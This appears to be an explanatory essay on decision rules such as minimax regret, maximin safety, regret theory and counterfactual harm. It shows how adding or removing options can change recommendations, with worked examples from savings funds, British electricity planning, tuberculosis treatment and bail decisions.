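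Z doesn't have to pay exactly £9 for this to happen. If Z pays nothing when rates fall, the rule picks Y for any gain between £6 and £13 when they rise. Below £6 it still picks X, and above £13 it picks Z. Comparing the funds in pairs would not reveal the switch, because X beats Y, X beats Z, and Y ties with Z.

### Which additions can matter

A new option changes the regrets of the existing options only if it beats all of them in at least one state. In each such state, it raises every existing option's regret by the same amount.

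A decoy therefore has no effect on minimax regret. Suppose we add to X and Y a fund that gains £6 or £1. It is worse than X in both states, and it beats Y only when rates fall. The best results are still £8 and £5, so the largest regrets of X and Y are still 3 and 4. An exact copy of X or Y would also change nothing. A fund that gains £6 or £4 would become the recommendation, because it is never more than £2 short of the best result, but X would still rank ahead of Y.

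Halpern and Leung (2018) state this property as an axiom in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*. They call an option *never strictly optimal* on a menu if, in every state, something on the menu does at least as well. *Independence of never strictly optimal alternatives* (INA) requires that adding such options never change how a rule ranks the others. It replaces the stronger requirement that adding any option leave the ranking unchanged. Anderson and Zachary report that the economist Jörg Stoye found a set of eight axioms, including a version of INA, that only minimax regret satisfies.

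INA gives no protection against an option that is excellent in one state and terrible in another. In Halpern and Leung's example, a robot falls downstairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. The fall has broken either one cake, which the client will tolerate, or ten, which the client won't. Carrying on gives 10,000 with one broken cake and −10,000 with ten. Going back for new cakes gives 0 either way. Opening the box to check takes 4,999 off the better payoff in each case, leaving 5,001 or −4,999. The largest regrets are 10,000 for carrying on, 10,000 for going back and 4,999 for checking, so the robot checks.

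Halpern and Leung then add a gamble with twice the stakes, which gives 20,000 or −20,000. The largest possible regret is now 14,999 for checking the box and 20,000 for the new gamble, but still 10,000 for carrying on. The robot therefore switches from checking the box to carrying on without looking. The extra option moves the choice from a cautious option to a risky one, whereas in the fund example it moved the choice to a fund with middling results in both states.

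### Measuring from the worst option

In *Maximin Safety*, Gulko and Leung (2018) propose a rule that mirrors minimax regret. An option's *safety* in a state is its own result minus the worst result on the menu in that state. *Maximin safety* picks the option whose smallest safety is largest. They illustrate it with hunters running from a bear, who each only have to outrun the slowest.

With X and Y alone, the worst results are £4 in state 1 and £2 in state 2. X has safeties of 4 and 0 and Y has 0 and 3, so they tie with a smallest safety of 0. Two options always tie under this rule unless one beats the other in every state. Adding the decoy that gains £6 or £1 lowers the worst result in state 2 to £1. X's safeties become 4 and 1 and Y's become 0 and 4, so the rule now picks X. This decoy resembles X and had no effect on minimax regret, but here it breaks the tie in X's favour.

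A decoy can also reverse a strict preference. Gulko and Leung give three options with payoffs in three states of (9, 2, 6), (5, 3, 7) and (4, 8, 8). The second option has a safety of 1 in every state, while each of the others is the worst in at least one state, so its smallest safety is 0. They then add a decoy that pays (1, 5, 6), which is worse than the third option in every state. The third option is no longer the worst in state 1, so its smallest safety rises to 2 and it overtakes the second option, whose smallest safety is still 1.

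The two rules differ in one axiom. Gulko and Leung replace INA with independence of never strictly *worst* alternatives, so only an option that is worst in some state can affect the others. They offer the rule partly to explain why people respond to decoys, but also defend it as a reasonable way to choose. They say that which axiom is more reasonable depends on the person and the problem.

The defence works best where people gain from staying ahead of the last in line, as the hunters do, and is harder to make for advice. Adding a bad fund to a saver's list neither helps nor harms her, since she was never going to end up with it by accident. If the adviser told her "I recommend X because the list now includes something worse", she could fairly reply that X is no better than it was. Minimax regret is easier to defend against this complaint, because Z is a fund she could have bought and might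 later wish she had.

### How far an unchosen option can move the advice

Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is better than all the others in even one state, adding a suitable new option can make it the minimax-regret choice. The new option has to be so good in that state that every existing option's regret is larger there than in any other state. The rule then ranks the existing options by how well they do in that state. The new option must also be bad enough in some other state that the rule won't pick it.

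This can promote a poor option. Suppose the saver's menu holds X, Y and a fund W, which gains £5.50 if rates rise but loses £50 if they fall. The largest regrets are £3.50 for X, £4 for Y and £58 for W, so the rule picks X. Adding a speculative fund that gains £70 if rates rise and loses the whole £100 if they fall changes the largest regrets to £68 for X, £65 for Y and £64.50 for W, with £108 for the new fund. The rule now picks W, although W beats Y by only 50p if rates rise and trails it by £54 if they fall.

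Changing how we combine the regrets doesn't remove the problem. Anderson and Zachary consider every rule that minimises some continuous function of an option's regrets, where higher regrets never improve the score. Their version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which applies to rankings, requires that changing the results of a third option never changes the order of two others. The only rules that satisfy it are those that amount to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities.

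The proof uses the fact that a third option changes the regrets of X and Y in a state by equal amounts. If such changes never affect how X and Y are ranked, the ranking can depend only on the difference between their regrets in each state. A continuous rule with that property must be a weighted sum, and we can scale the weights to read them as probabilities. The best available result in each state then adds the same constant to every option's score, so it doesn't affect the comparison. A planner who wants a regret-based rule that ignores third options therefore has to supply probabilities, and will rank the options the same way as someone who maximises the expected result.

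Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring each option against the median result in each state instead of the best one, because a single extreme entry hardly moves a median. This would stop the trick with the speculative fund, but it gives up INA. With only X and Y listed, the medians in the two states are £6 and £3.50. X's worst shortfall from them is £1.50 and Y's is £2, so the rule picks X. Adding an ordinary decoy that gains £3 or £4, which is worse than Y in both states, makes both medians £4. X's worst shortfall rises to £2 and Y's falls to zero, so the rule picks Y. A seller could therefore still change the recommendation by listing a poor option.

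### Planning Britain's electricity supply

Great Britain has used minimax regret for large public spending decisions. National Grid ESO, then the operator of its electricity system, published a report each year recommending how much generating capacity to secure for a coming winter. Anderson and Zachary examined the 2015 report, for the winter of 2019–20. The planners put the cost of unmet demand at £17,000 per megawatt-hour and the cost of new capacity at £49,000 per megawatt. They calculated the cost of every possible level of capacity in 19 scenarios, of which five were core scenarios and the rest were variations such as a harsh winter. They then used minimax regret to choose which level to recommend.

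The two most extreme of the 19 scenarios determined the answer of 47.8 gigawatts. The other 17 could have changed without affecting it, provided none became more extreme than those two. Anderson and Zachary prove that, under fairly general conditions, this always happens when planners use the rule to set a single quantity. The rule balances the waste from buying too much capacity, which is greatest in the scenario that needs least, against the damage from buying too little, which is greatest in the scenario that needs most.

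A government-appointed panel of technical experts reviews the report each year. In 2021 the panel raised a concern about how extreme the two scenarios behind that year's recommendation were. Anderson and Zachary had presented their own analysis to National Grid ESO earlier. In its 2017 report, the company tested its scenarios much more thoroughly, and that year's recommendation held up. Anderson and Zachary's general criticism is that the rule largely replaces the problem of choosing probabilities with that of choosing extreme scenarios. Someone has to decide how cold the coldest imaginable winter is, and that decision may be as arbitrary as choosing a probability.

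The menu caused no trouble in this case because the planners could choose any level of capacity. The best level for each scenario was already on the menu, so no added level could have beaten it. The menu is more likely to cause trouble when a planner has to choose among proposals from different firms. National Grid ESO also used minimax regret in its yearly decisions about which transmission network improvements to start, and Anderson and Zachary use a made-up example to show what can go wrong with choices like these.

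The three proposed projects are a cable, a substation and a battery, and the planner can approve any combination. The table gives the cost of each project in three scenarios, with savings as negative numbers.

| Project | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Substation | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Battery | 0 | 3 | −2 |

If nobody proposes the battery, the planner approves the cable and the substation, a combination that is never more than 1 worse than the best available. If the battery is also proposed, building it with the substation would save 4 in scenario C. The cable and the substation save only 1 in that scenario, so their largest regret rises to 3. The substation alone is never more than 2 worse than the best, so the planner approves only that. A firm could therefore block a rival's cable by proposing a battery that it never expected to build.

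### Options that have gone and data that have arrived

Removing an option can change the advice as much as adding one, which causes problems when someone carries out a plan in stages. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, describe a student with an exam in two days. She can study on both days, play today and study tomorrow, or play on both days, and the exam may be hard or easy. With numbers that fit their conditions, studying on both days is worth 10 if the exam is hard and 0 if it is easy. Playing and then studying is worth 5 either way. Playing on both days is worth 4 if the exam is hard and 8 if it is easy.

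The largest regret is 8 for studying twice, 5 for playing and then studying, and 6 for playing twice, so she plans to play today and study tomorrow. By tomorrow, she can no longer study on both days. If she drops that option from the menu, the best result for a hard exam falls from 10 to 5. The largest regret is then 3 for studying and 1 for playing, so she plays again. She abandons her plan because the menu got shorter, although her preferences and her information about the exam have not changed.

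If she keeps counting the option she gave up, the regrets are still 5 and 6, so she studies. Halpern and Leung prove that counting lost options always prevents such reversals when the chooser learns nothing between the stages. When she does learn something, counting them is still necessary to rule out reversals in general, but it is no longer enough. An AI adviser that minimises regret and is consulted at every stage would also have to choose whether to count lost options. It would be odd for it to tell a saver to change funds because a third fund, which she turned down months ago, has closed.

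New data can also make a regret-minimising plan look wrong. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, study plans that specify, before a trial starts, which treatment to recommend after each possible set of results. They call a criterion *dynamically consistent* if the action its best plan prescribes is still best after the results are in. If a coin toss decides which of two treatments each patient gets, the minimax-regret plan is to recommend the treatment with the higher number of successes minus failures.

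In an example that Lim and Park take from Stoye, 1,000 patients get the old treatment and 550 recover, while 100 get the new one and 99 recover. Recoveries exceed failures by 100 for the old treatment and by 98 for the new one, so the plan recommends a treatment that worked 55% of the time over one that worked 99% of the time. Lim and Park show that a Bayesian using the plan's worst-case beliefs to defend this choice would have to be certain that the two success rates differ by about 2 percentage points. In the data, they differ by 44 points, with a standard error below 2.

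A fair coin would almost never split 1,100 patients that unevenly, so the plan's choice in that case hardly affects its average performance. But milder versions of the case occur in real data. Lim and Park applied the plan to an experiment in Saudi Arabia, in which researchers told some men how many other men supported women working outside the home. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 men who got the information signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 1 of the 16 who didn't. The plan would have withheld the information, because the surplus was −16 among the men who got it and −14 among those who didn't. Lim and Park found 18 subgroups where the plan would have withheld the information although a conventional test, at the 5% or 10% level, favoured giving it.

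Lim and Park's remedy is to minimise the largest regret over only the states that remain plausible after the data arrive, such as those inside a confidence interval. In the treatment problem, this means recommending whichever treatment had the higher success rate. The new criterion still satisfies INA and is still menu-dependent. An option the adviser doesn't recommend can change the advice if it would be best in a plausible state.

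### Is a bounded shortfall a good reason?

When the adviser switches from X to Y, it can give the saver a true explanation: "With Y you will never be more than £4 behind the best fund on this list, and with X you could be £7 behind." This explanation refers to the menu and gives the exact reason for the switch. Whether it also justifies the switch depends on whether the saver cares about being behind.

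The trustees of a pension scheme may have to answer to members who compare their results with those of the funds they turned down, and a public official may face the same questions from an auditor. For them, a large shortfall is a real harm, and Z's presence on the list increases the shortfall they risk by choosing X. But for a saver who only wants the money, X will pay £8 or £2 and Y will pay £4 or £5 whether or not Z exists, so any good reason she had to prefer X when there were two funds still holds.

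Another argument for minimax regret is that it doesn't need probabilities. Anderson and Zachary note that this appeals to public bodies, which want a clear procedure that nobody can accuse of favouritism. But picking the option with the best worst result doesn't need probabilities either, and that rule isn't menu-dependent, as it picks Y from both lists. The usual complaint against it is that one disastrous state can determine the choice. Suppose one option gives 100 in normal times and 1 in a disaster, while another gives 50 and 2. The best-worst-result rule picks the second, giving up 50 in normal times to gain 1 in a disaster. Minimax regret picks the first. Anderson and Zachary also compared the rules on randomly generated problems with three options and two equally likely states, where costs ranged from 0 to 1. Minimising the largest regret led to a slightly lower average cost, 0.329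 against 0.343 for minimising the largest cost.

A more serious problem is that minimax regret can recommend an option that no probabilities would support. Anderson and Zachary construct one such case, and Y is another once Z is on the menu. X has the highest average gain if the probability of state 1 is above about 47%, and Z has the highest if it is below that. Y comes closest at the crossover point, where it is still 27p behind. The saver could also put half her money in X and half in Z, which would gain £4 if rates fall and £5.50 if they rise. That is as good as Y in one state and better in the other, so an adviser that allows split investments should never recommend putting everything in Y from this list. Patients can't usually take half of each treatment, and for choices like that an option like Y remains a defensible compromise for someone who has no idea which state is likelier. An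 adviser with even a rough idea of the probabilities has less justification for recommending it.

The objection that an unchosen option decides the recommendation is strongest when that option was never really available. If Z has closed to new investors, or the saver has already ruled it out on ethical grounds, she isn't giving up its £9 by choosing X. The adviser should remove such options before it computes regrets. It should also check the claimed payoffs, since the speculative fund raised W's ranking only because of its claimed £70 gain. These precautions don't help when somebody adds a genuine option for strategic reasons, as with the battery. The planner then has to decide whether being able to say "we were never far from the best" is worth letting bidders influence the result this way.

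### Regret theory

Economists use the similar name *regret theory* for something else: an account of how people choose under risk, which David Bell and, independently, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982. It uses probabilities and doesn't look for the worst case. Bikhchandani and Segal (2018), in *Regret in the Small and in the Large*, give the formula for comparing two options. The chooser prefers X to Y if

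p₁ψ(x₁, y₁) + p₂ψ(x₂, y₂) + … > 0,

where pᵢ is the probability of state i, and xᵢ and yᵢ are what X and Y pay in that state. The function ψ(x, y) measures how glad she would be to get x when she could have had y. Getting y when she could have had x feels equally bad, so ψ(y, x) = −ψ(x, y).

If ψ is the difference between the utilities of the two results, this is ordinary expected utility. Regret theory usually adds *regret aversion*, the assumption that a large gap counts for more than the sum of the smaller gaps that make it up. That is, ψ(x, z) > ψ(x, y) + ψ(y, z) for any x > y > z.

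Regret aversion can produce a cycle. Suppose there are three equally likely states and three tickets, where A pays (8, 4, 0), B pays (0, 8, 4) and C pays (4, 0, 8). Compared with B, A wins by 8 in one state and loses by 4 in each of the other two. If we square the gaps, for example, A's average advantage is (64 − 16 − 16)/3 = 32/3, so the chooser prefers A to B. The same calculation favours B over C and C over A. Minimax regret produces the same cycle if we compare the tickets in pairs, since A is never more than 4 behind B, while B can be 8 behind A. The squared-gap formula doesn't determine a choice from all three, but any choice would break contraction consistency, as with every cycle.

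Humphrey (1998), in *Non-transitive Choice*, looked for such cycles among 80 people, mostly students at the University of Nottingham. In one set of questions, A offered a 30% chance of £18, B a 60% chance of £8 and C a certain £4. Each subject chose between every pair. After a subject answered all the questions, the experimenter picked one at random and played it for real money. Regret aversion allows people to choose B over A, C over B and A over C, but rules out the reverse cycle. Each choice in a cycle needs a positive advantage, so the three advantages must have a positive sum. Regret aversion guarantees a positive sum in the first direction and therefore a negative sum in the reverse.

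Humphrey ran nine versions with different prizes and displays. Between 7.5% and 17.5% of subjects showed the predicted cycle, and between 0 and 2.5% showed the reverse. The difference was statistically significant in eight of the nine versions. Random mistakes would have produced both cycles about equally often, so the pattern was systematic. Regret may not have been the only cause. Humphrey found some evidence for an earlier explanation, that people give a prize more weight when the display shows it as two separate chances, but this couldn't account for all the cycles. Humphrey concluded that regret theory fitted best if it also allowed for how easily the display let people compare the two options state by state.

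These were choices about a few pounds, and Bikhchandani and Segal doubt that the cycles carry over to pensions or insurance. The gap between 8 and 0 may feel significant when the gaps between 8 and 4 and between 4 and 0 don't, but nobody would call a gap of 4,000 insignificant. Humphrey did find that raising the average prize by 75% made little difference, though the top prizes in those questions were only about £30. Bikhchandani and Segal also prove that if the formula above produces a cycle anywhere, it produces cycles among slight variations of every option, however large the sums. Restricting cycles to small stakes therefore requires a more general version that doesn't simply add up the terms.

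Regret theory is therefore a weaker basis for advice than minimax regret, even though it describes people's choices better. In each version of Humphrey's study, at least 80% of subjects made choices without a cycle. An adviser that applied one regret-averse formula to everyone could give circular recommendations to people whose preferences are not circular.

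## Rules that avoid harm or answer complaints

Minimax regret measures each option against the best result on the menu. A doctor who promises to do no harm usually uses a different baseline, such as what would have happened to the patient without treatment. Whether the menu affects a harm-avoiding adviser's recommendations depends largely on whether the adviser takes its baseline from the menu.

### Harm from a fixed baseline

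In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but according to the paper, doctors systematically favour treatment 1. Anyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died anyway, whereas some of those who die after treatment 2 would have lived without it.

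*Counterfactual harm* measures this difference. It is the amount by which a person ends up worse off than under a *baseline action*, here no treatment, or zero if she is no worse off. Benefit is the amount by which she ends up better off, or zero if she is no better off. Suppose survival is worth 1 and death 0. Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of all patients would survive untreated and the treatment kills 20% of that half, assuming fatal reactions are unrelated to a patient's resistance to the disease.

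| Action | Survival | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Score if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the baseline. This gain is 0.3 for both treatments, so an adviser that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them. *Harm-penalised utility* subtracts an extra penalty for harm and scores each option as U − λh, where U is the option's utility, h is its harm and λ measures the adviser's aversion to causing harm. Treatment 1 ranks first for any λ above zero.

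This rule is not menu-dependent as long as the baseline is leaving the patient untreated. Each treatment's score depends only on its own results and on what would have happened without it, so adding a third treatment doesn't change the scores already in the table. An adviser can use this baseline even if the clinic doesn't offer it and nobody would consider it.

Richens and colleagues also use an investment example to show how the penalty differs from ordinary caution. Alice has invested $80 and expects to get back $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up by as much as 20 times, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises the expected return scales it up 20 times, which would turn a loss of $100 into one of $2,000. An assistant that penalises variance never makes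 the clever trade, however risk-averse it is, because rescaling or cancelling always scores better. An assistant that penalises harm, with Alice's original investment as the baseline, takes the certain $10 once λ exceeds about 12. Richens and colleagues also modelled the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole and found that a dose slightly below the most effective one would reduce expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

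The harm figures are hard to find because no patient both takes a drug and goes without it. Trials of treatments 1 and 2 would give identical results, with 20% of patients dying on the drug and 50% without it. Those results are compatible with an expected harm anywhere from 0 to 0.2 for either treatment, so telling the treatments apart requires knowing how the drugs work. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an observer can't infer from an AI's behaviour alone how harmful it believes its decisions to be. An adviser that claims to avoid harm should therefore disclose its baseline and its harm estimates along with its recommendation.

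### Choosing the baseline

Richens and colleagues let whoever is asking about harm choose the baseline. In one of their cases, guidelines require a doctor to give treatment 1, but the doctor does nothing and the patient dies. The natural baseline is treatment 1, so the doctor's inaction was harmful. A passer-by with no duty of care also does nothing. Here the natural baseline is doing nothing, so the passer-by has failed to help but hasn't harmed anyone. In both cases the baseline reflects what the person was supposed to do.

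Measuring harm against standard care can make recommendations depend on the menu again, because standard care can depend on what is available. Suppose a clinic's standard care is treatment 1 if the clinic stocks it and no treatment otherwise, and λ is 4. Without treatment 1, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, and no treatment scores 0.5. Once the clinic stocks treatment 1, a patient counts as harmed if she dies when treatment 1 would have saved her. If the causes of death are independent, this happens to 16% of patients on treatment 2 and 30% of those left untreated. Treatment 2 now scores 0.16 and no treatment −0.7, so treatment 2 ranks higher. The adviser recommends treatment 1 to most patients, but a patient who can't take it and goes to the next option on the list is advised to take treatment 2, while a patient at a clinic that never had treatment 1 is advised to go untreated.

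This can happen even when the adviser doesn't recommend the new option. Suppose X and Y each save 70% of patients. X saves everyone who would live untreated, but 20% of all patients would live untreated and die on Y. With no treatment as the baseline and λ at 1, X scores 0.7 and Y scores 0.5. The clinic then acquires Z, an older drug that saves 40% of patients and becomes the baseline because it counts as standard care. Y saves everyone whom Z would save, but 20% of all patients would live on Z and die on X. The scores are now 0.5 for X, 0.7 for Y and 0.4 for Z, so the adviser switches from X to Y.

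If patients are entitled to expect standard care, this switch has a better defence than most, because a patient who would have lived on Z but dies on X has lost something the clinic owed her. The defence fails if Z became the baseline only because someone listed it. An adviser that takes its baseline from professional duties should be able to specify which duty.

### Comparing with everything available

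In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object to using no treatment as the baseline. By that baseline, a doctor who treated nobody would harm nobody, so someone who only wanted to minimise harm would leave patients untreated rather than give them treatment 2, which saves 30 more in every hundred. Beckers and colleagues instead compare an action with every alternative, and count someone as harmed only if she ends up below a *default utility*, the level of well-being treated as normal. In this example they set the default at being cured, because such effective treatments exist. Treatment 1 then harms the 16% of patients who die on it but would have lived on treatment 2, while treatment 2 harms 20%.

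That 20% includes the 4% of patients whom no listed treatment would have saved. Beckers and colleagues count them as harmed because the drug killed them before the disease could. Without them, both treatments harm 16%. The figures match because comparing each patient's result with the best she could have had adds the same amount to every option's average shortfall, as it does for average regret. Treatment 1's measured harm therefore rises from zero to 16% when treatment 2 joins the list, but with a fixed default this doesn't affect how the two rank. Counting the extra 4% does make the ranking depend somewhat on the menu. Adding a drug that saves everyone would raise treatment 1's harm to 20% and leave treatment 2's at 20%, so the adviser would no longer prefer treatment 1.

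The default can have a larger effect. In another of their examples, a patient can take medication that keeps her stable, with a utility of 0.5, or have surgery, which kills her with a small probability p and otherwise cures her, with a utility of 1. If the default is 1, the medication does a harm of 0.5 and the surgery an expected harm of p, so surgery is less harmful. If she has got used to the medication and the default is 0.5, the medication does no harm and the surgery does an expected harm of 0.5p. An adviser that raised the default whenever a better treatment appeared could therefore switch its recommendation from medication to surgery without learning anything new about either.

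Richens and colleagues reply that calling an action the baseline doesn't make it harmless in any absolute sense. Their rule also counts benefits, and it ranks treatment 2 above no treatment for any λ below 3. They point out that medical researchers normally measure a drug's harms against a control group. No patient does worse on treatment 1 than she would untreated, so they would say that treatment 1 benefits some patients less than treatment 2 would, but harms none.

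Richens and colleagues also attack the definition of causing harm that Beckers and colleagues use. An officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer doesn't. The soldier would have died either way. But the definition allows us to imagine the rescue while holding fixed the fact that the first sniper didn't fire, so the officer counts as having harmed him. Richens and colleagues think this is plainly wrong. They seem to be right about this example, but it is a problem for how the definition treats causes, not for comparing an action with several alternatives.

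### A cycle among tuberculosis treatments

The baseline can also change during the comparison. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) describe a hypothetical tuberculosis clinic that compares each new treatment with the one it currently uses. The table lists the possible outcomes from worst to best, the proportion of patients who have each outcome, and three scales for valuing the outcomes.

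| Outcome | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 1/6 | – | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Infection that resists strong antibiotics | – | 1/2 | – | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Infection that resists weak antibiotics | – | – | 5/6 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Latent infection | 5/6 | – | – | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Cure with side effects | – | 1/2 | – | 5 | 9 | 9 |
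| Cure without side effects | – | – | 1/6 | 6 | 10 | 10 |

The clinic ignores the scales at first. It switches to a new treatment if a patient is at least as likely to do better on it as to do worse. Trials can't show how the same patient would fare on two treatments, so they give only bounds on these probabilities.

Strong antibiotics leave a patient worse off only if she would have had a latent infection untreated and instead gets the infection that resists them. Half the patients on these drugs get that infection, and at most a sixth of all patients both get it and would have died untreated. The probability of harm is therefore between 1/3 and 1/2, and the probability of benefit is between 1/2 and 2/3, so the clinic switches to strong antibiotics. By the same reasoning, weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients, so the clinic then switches to weak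 antibiotics.

Weak antibiotics, however, are better than no treatment only for patients who would have died untreated or whom the drugs cure completely. No treatment is better for the rest, who make up between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients. So after two switches that followed its rule, the clinic should, by the same rule, go back to no treatment, where it started. The cycle doesn't depend on an unlucky combination of patients. For example, if each patient's results under the three treatments are independent, the probabilities that the three switches benefit a patient are 7/12, 7/12 and 25/36.

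The clinic's final advice depends on the order of the comparisons. If it first compares no treatment with strong antibiotics, strong antibiotics win and then lose to weak ones. If it first compares no treatment with weak antibiotics, no treatment wins and then loses to strong antibiotics. If it first compares the two drugs, weak antibiotics win and then lose to no treatment. Apart from exact ties, the treatment added last wins, so a manufacturer would gain by delaying its trial until its rival's was finished.

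Fixing the baseline removes the cycle, but the clinic then has to choose one. Suppose it ranks treatments by how much more likely they are to help than to harm, compared with the baseline. Each baseline gives a consistent ranking, but all three rankings differ. If the baseline is no treatment, the order from best to worst is strong antibiotics, no treatment, weak antibiotics. If the baseline is strong antibiotics, the order is weak antibiotics, strong antibiotics, no treatment. If the baseline is weak antibiotics, the order is no treatment, weak antibiotics, strong antibiotics.

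Sawant and Stensrud attribute the cycle to the rule counting small and large harms alike. The first switch saves some patients from death and the second spares some patients nausea, but the rule gives both gains the same weight. Giving more weight to harms than to benefits doesn't correct this. If a harm counts more than twice as much as a benefit, the clinic never switches away from no treatment, and a sixth of its patients die.

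This diagnosis also limits the scope of the objection. Richens and colleagues measure the size of a harm, not just whether it occurs. Suppose an adviser approves a switch only when the expected benefit exceeds (1 + λ) times the expected harm, with λ ≥ 0. Every approved switch raises expected utility, so a series of them can never lead back to its starting point.

The order in which an adviser considers treatments can still matter. Suppose λ is 1 and the patient is untreated. An adviser that considers treatment 2 first approves it, since its benefit is 0.4 and its harm is 0.1. It then considers treatment 1, which would help 16% of patients on treatment 2 and harm another 16%, so it stays with treatment 2. If it had considered treatment 1 first, it would have stayed with treatment 1. An adviser can avoid this by scoring every option against one baseline before it recommends anything.

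### Expected utility and its price

Sawant and Stensrud propose avoiding *interventionist harm*. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, introduced the term for giving a patient a treatment on which people like her do worse on average than they would without it. They appeal to the way medical ethics treats risk. If trials show that two drugs are equally good, a doctor who prescribes either has given proper care, even though some patients would have done better on the other one. Avoiding interventionist harm amounts to maximising expected utility, which rules out cycles because it gives each treatment a single number, and that number doesn't depend on the other options.

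Someone has to choose the numbers, though. On scale 1 in the table, the outcomes are numbered from 1 to 6, and all three treatments average 3.5. On scale 2, strong antibiotics average 6, weak ones 5 and no treatment about 4.2. Scale 3 reverses that ranking, with no treatment averaging about 6.7, weak antibiotics about 5.8 and strong ones 5. All three scales put the outcomes in the same order, and Sawant and Stensrud note that a suitable scale can produce any ranking of the treatments.

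Scale 2 would suit a patient who thinks any remaining infection is far worse than a cure, and Scale 3 would suit one who could live with a latent infection but dreads a resistant one. An AI adviser would have to find out which view its patient holds. This is a burden, but the patient's priorities are a better basis for the advice than the order in which researchers finished their trials.

Expected utility also ranks treatments 1 and 2 equal, so it loses the distinction that made harm interesting. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, who defend the counterfactual approach, argue that doctors need it to detect dangerous drugs. In their example, a drug lowers men's death rate by 28 percentage points in a trial. Adding data on men who chose for themselves whether to take it shows that 21% of all men would die with the drug and live without it.

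Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that all of these men would have declined the drug. Among men who would have declined it, the drug raises the death rate by 70 points, so an analysis of averages also finds the danger once it separates men by what they would have chosen. They prove that when researchers can properly combine the two kinds of data, the two approaches detect harm in exactly the same cases. The proof covers a single treatment with a yes-or-no outcome, and it concerns only whether the data reveal harm, not how an adviser should weigh a harm expected on other grounds.

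### Consistent on each menu but not between menus

Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, address the objection that such rules are incoherent. They let the loss from a decision depend on what would have happened under every available decision. A companion paper, *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), shows that the resulting preferences are transitive if they are defined over complete descriptions that include what would have happened otherwise.

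The tuberculosis cycle doesn't contradict this. A loss function gives each option on a menu one number, so its ranking of those options can't form a cycle. The clinic got a cycle because it changed the baseline from one pair to the next. But a loss that depends on every available decision may change when the list changes, so transitivity on each menu doesn't guarantee contraction consistency between menus. For example, minimax regret violates contraction consistency, and regret is one of Koch and Imai's examples of a counterfactual loss.

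Another of their examples makes a better case for menu dependence. A judge can release someone awaiting trial, release him under electronic supervision, or detain him. The loss includes the harm from any crime, the burden of the decision itself, and a penalty for each more lenient decision that would also have prevented a crime. Suppose a crime adds 10 to the loss, supervision adds 2, detention adds 4, and each penalty adds 1. The person has a 50% chance of offending if released, a 30% chance if supervised, and no chance if detained.

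| Decision | Crime and decision costs | Penalty if supervision is unavailable | Total | Penalty if supervision is available | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | **5** |
| Supervise | 5 | – | – | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Detain | 4 | 0.5 | **4.5** | 1.2 | 5.2 |

The judge detains him when the only options are detention and release, but releases him when supervision is added, even though supervision is the worst of the three. Many people would accept the reason for the change, which is that detention is harder to justify to someone when a milder measure would probably have been enough. The result is still awkward, because the detainee objected that a tag would have worked, and the judge responds by releasing him without one. A judge who takes the objection seriously might instead ask whether supervision is really as bad as the calculation assumes.

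This loss is a sum of terms that each involve one possible outcome, so, unlike most measures of harm, it can be calculated from each decision's separate success rate alone. Koch and Imai prove that, under the usual conditions for learning from trials, data can settle comparisons between decisions only for *additive* losses like this one. An additive loss always ranks two options as some ordinary loss would, meaning one that depends only on what actually happened, but with three or more options it can lead to recommendations that no ordinary loss would produce.

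### Complaints between people

The detainee objects to a burden that the judge would place on him for other people's benefit. Many decisions impose such burdens, and some philosophers think the right choice is the one the decision-maker can best justify to each person affected. Suppose the columns of the regret table now stand for two people, Ann and Ben, who share a family trust. X pays Ann £8 and Ben £2, Y pays Ann £4 and Ben £5, and Z pays Ann £0 and Ben £9. A person's *complaint* against an option is how much less it pays them than the most they could have had.

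The complaints then equal the regrets. With only X and Y available, the largest are Ben's £3 against X and Ann's £4 against Y, so an adviser that minimises the largest complaint recommends X. Adding Z raises Ben's complaint against X to £7, and the adviser switches to Y. But complaints matter for a different reason than regrets do. The saver will end up in only one of the two states, so she can weigh a bad result in one against a good result in the other, whereas Ann's £8 does not compensate Ben for his £2 unless she gives him some of it.

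The best-known theory of this kind is T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism*, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On this view, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Whether Ben can reasonably reject a principle depends on the burden it puts on him and on the burdens that the alternatives would put on other people. Justifying a choice to Ben therefore means comparing it with what else was possible. If X and Y are the only options, Ann can tell him that sparing him a loss of £3 would cost her £4. She couldn't give him this answer if nobody were allowed to consider the alternatives.

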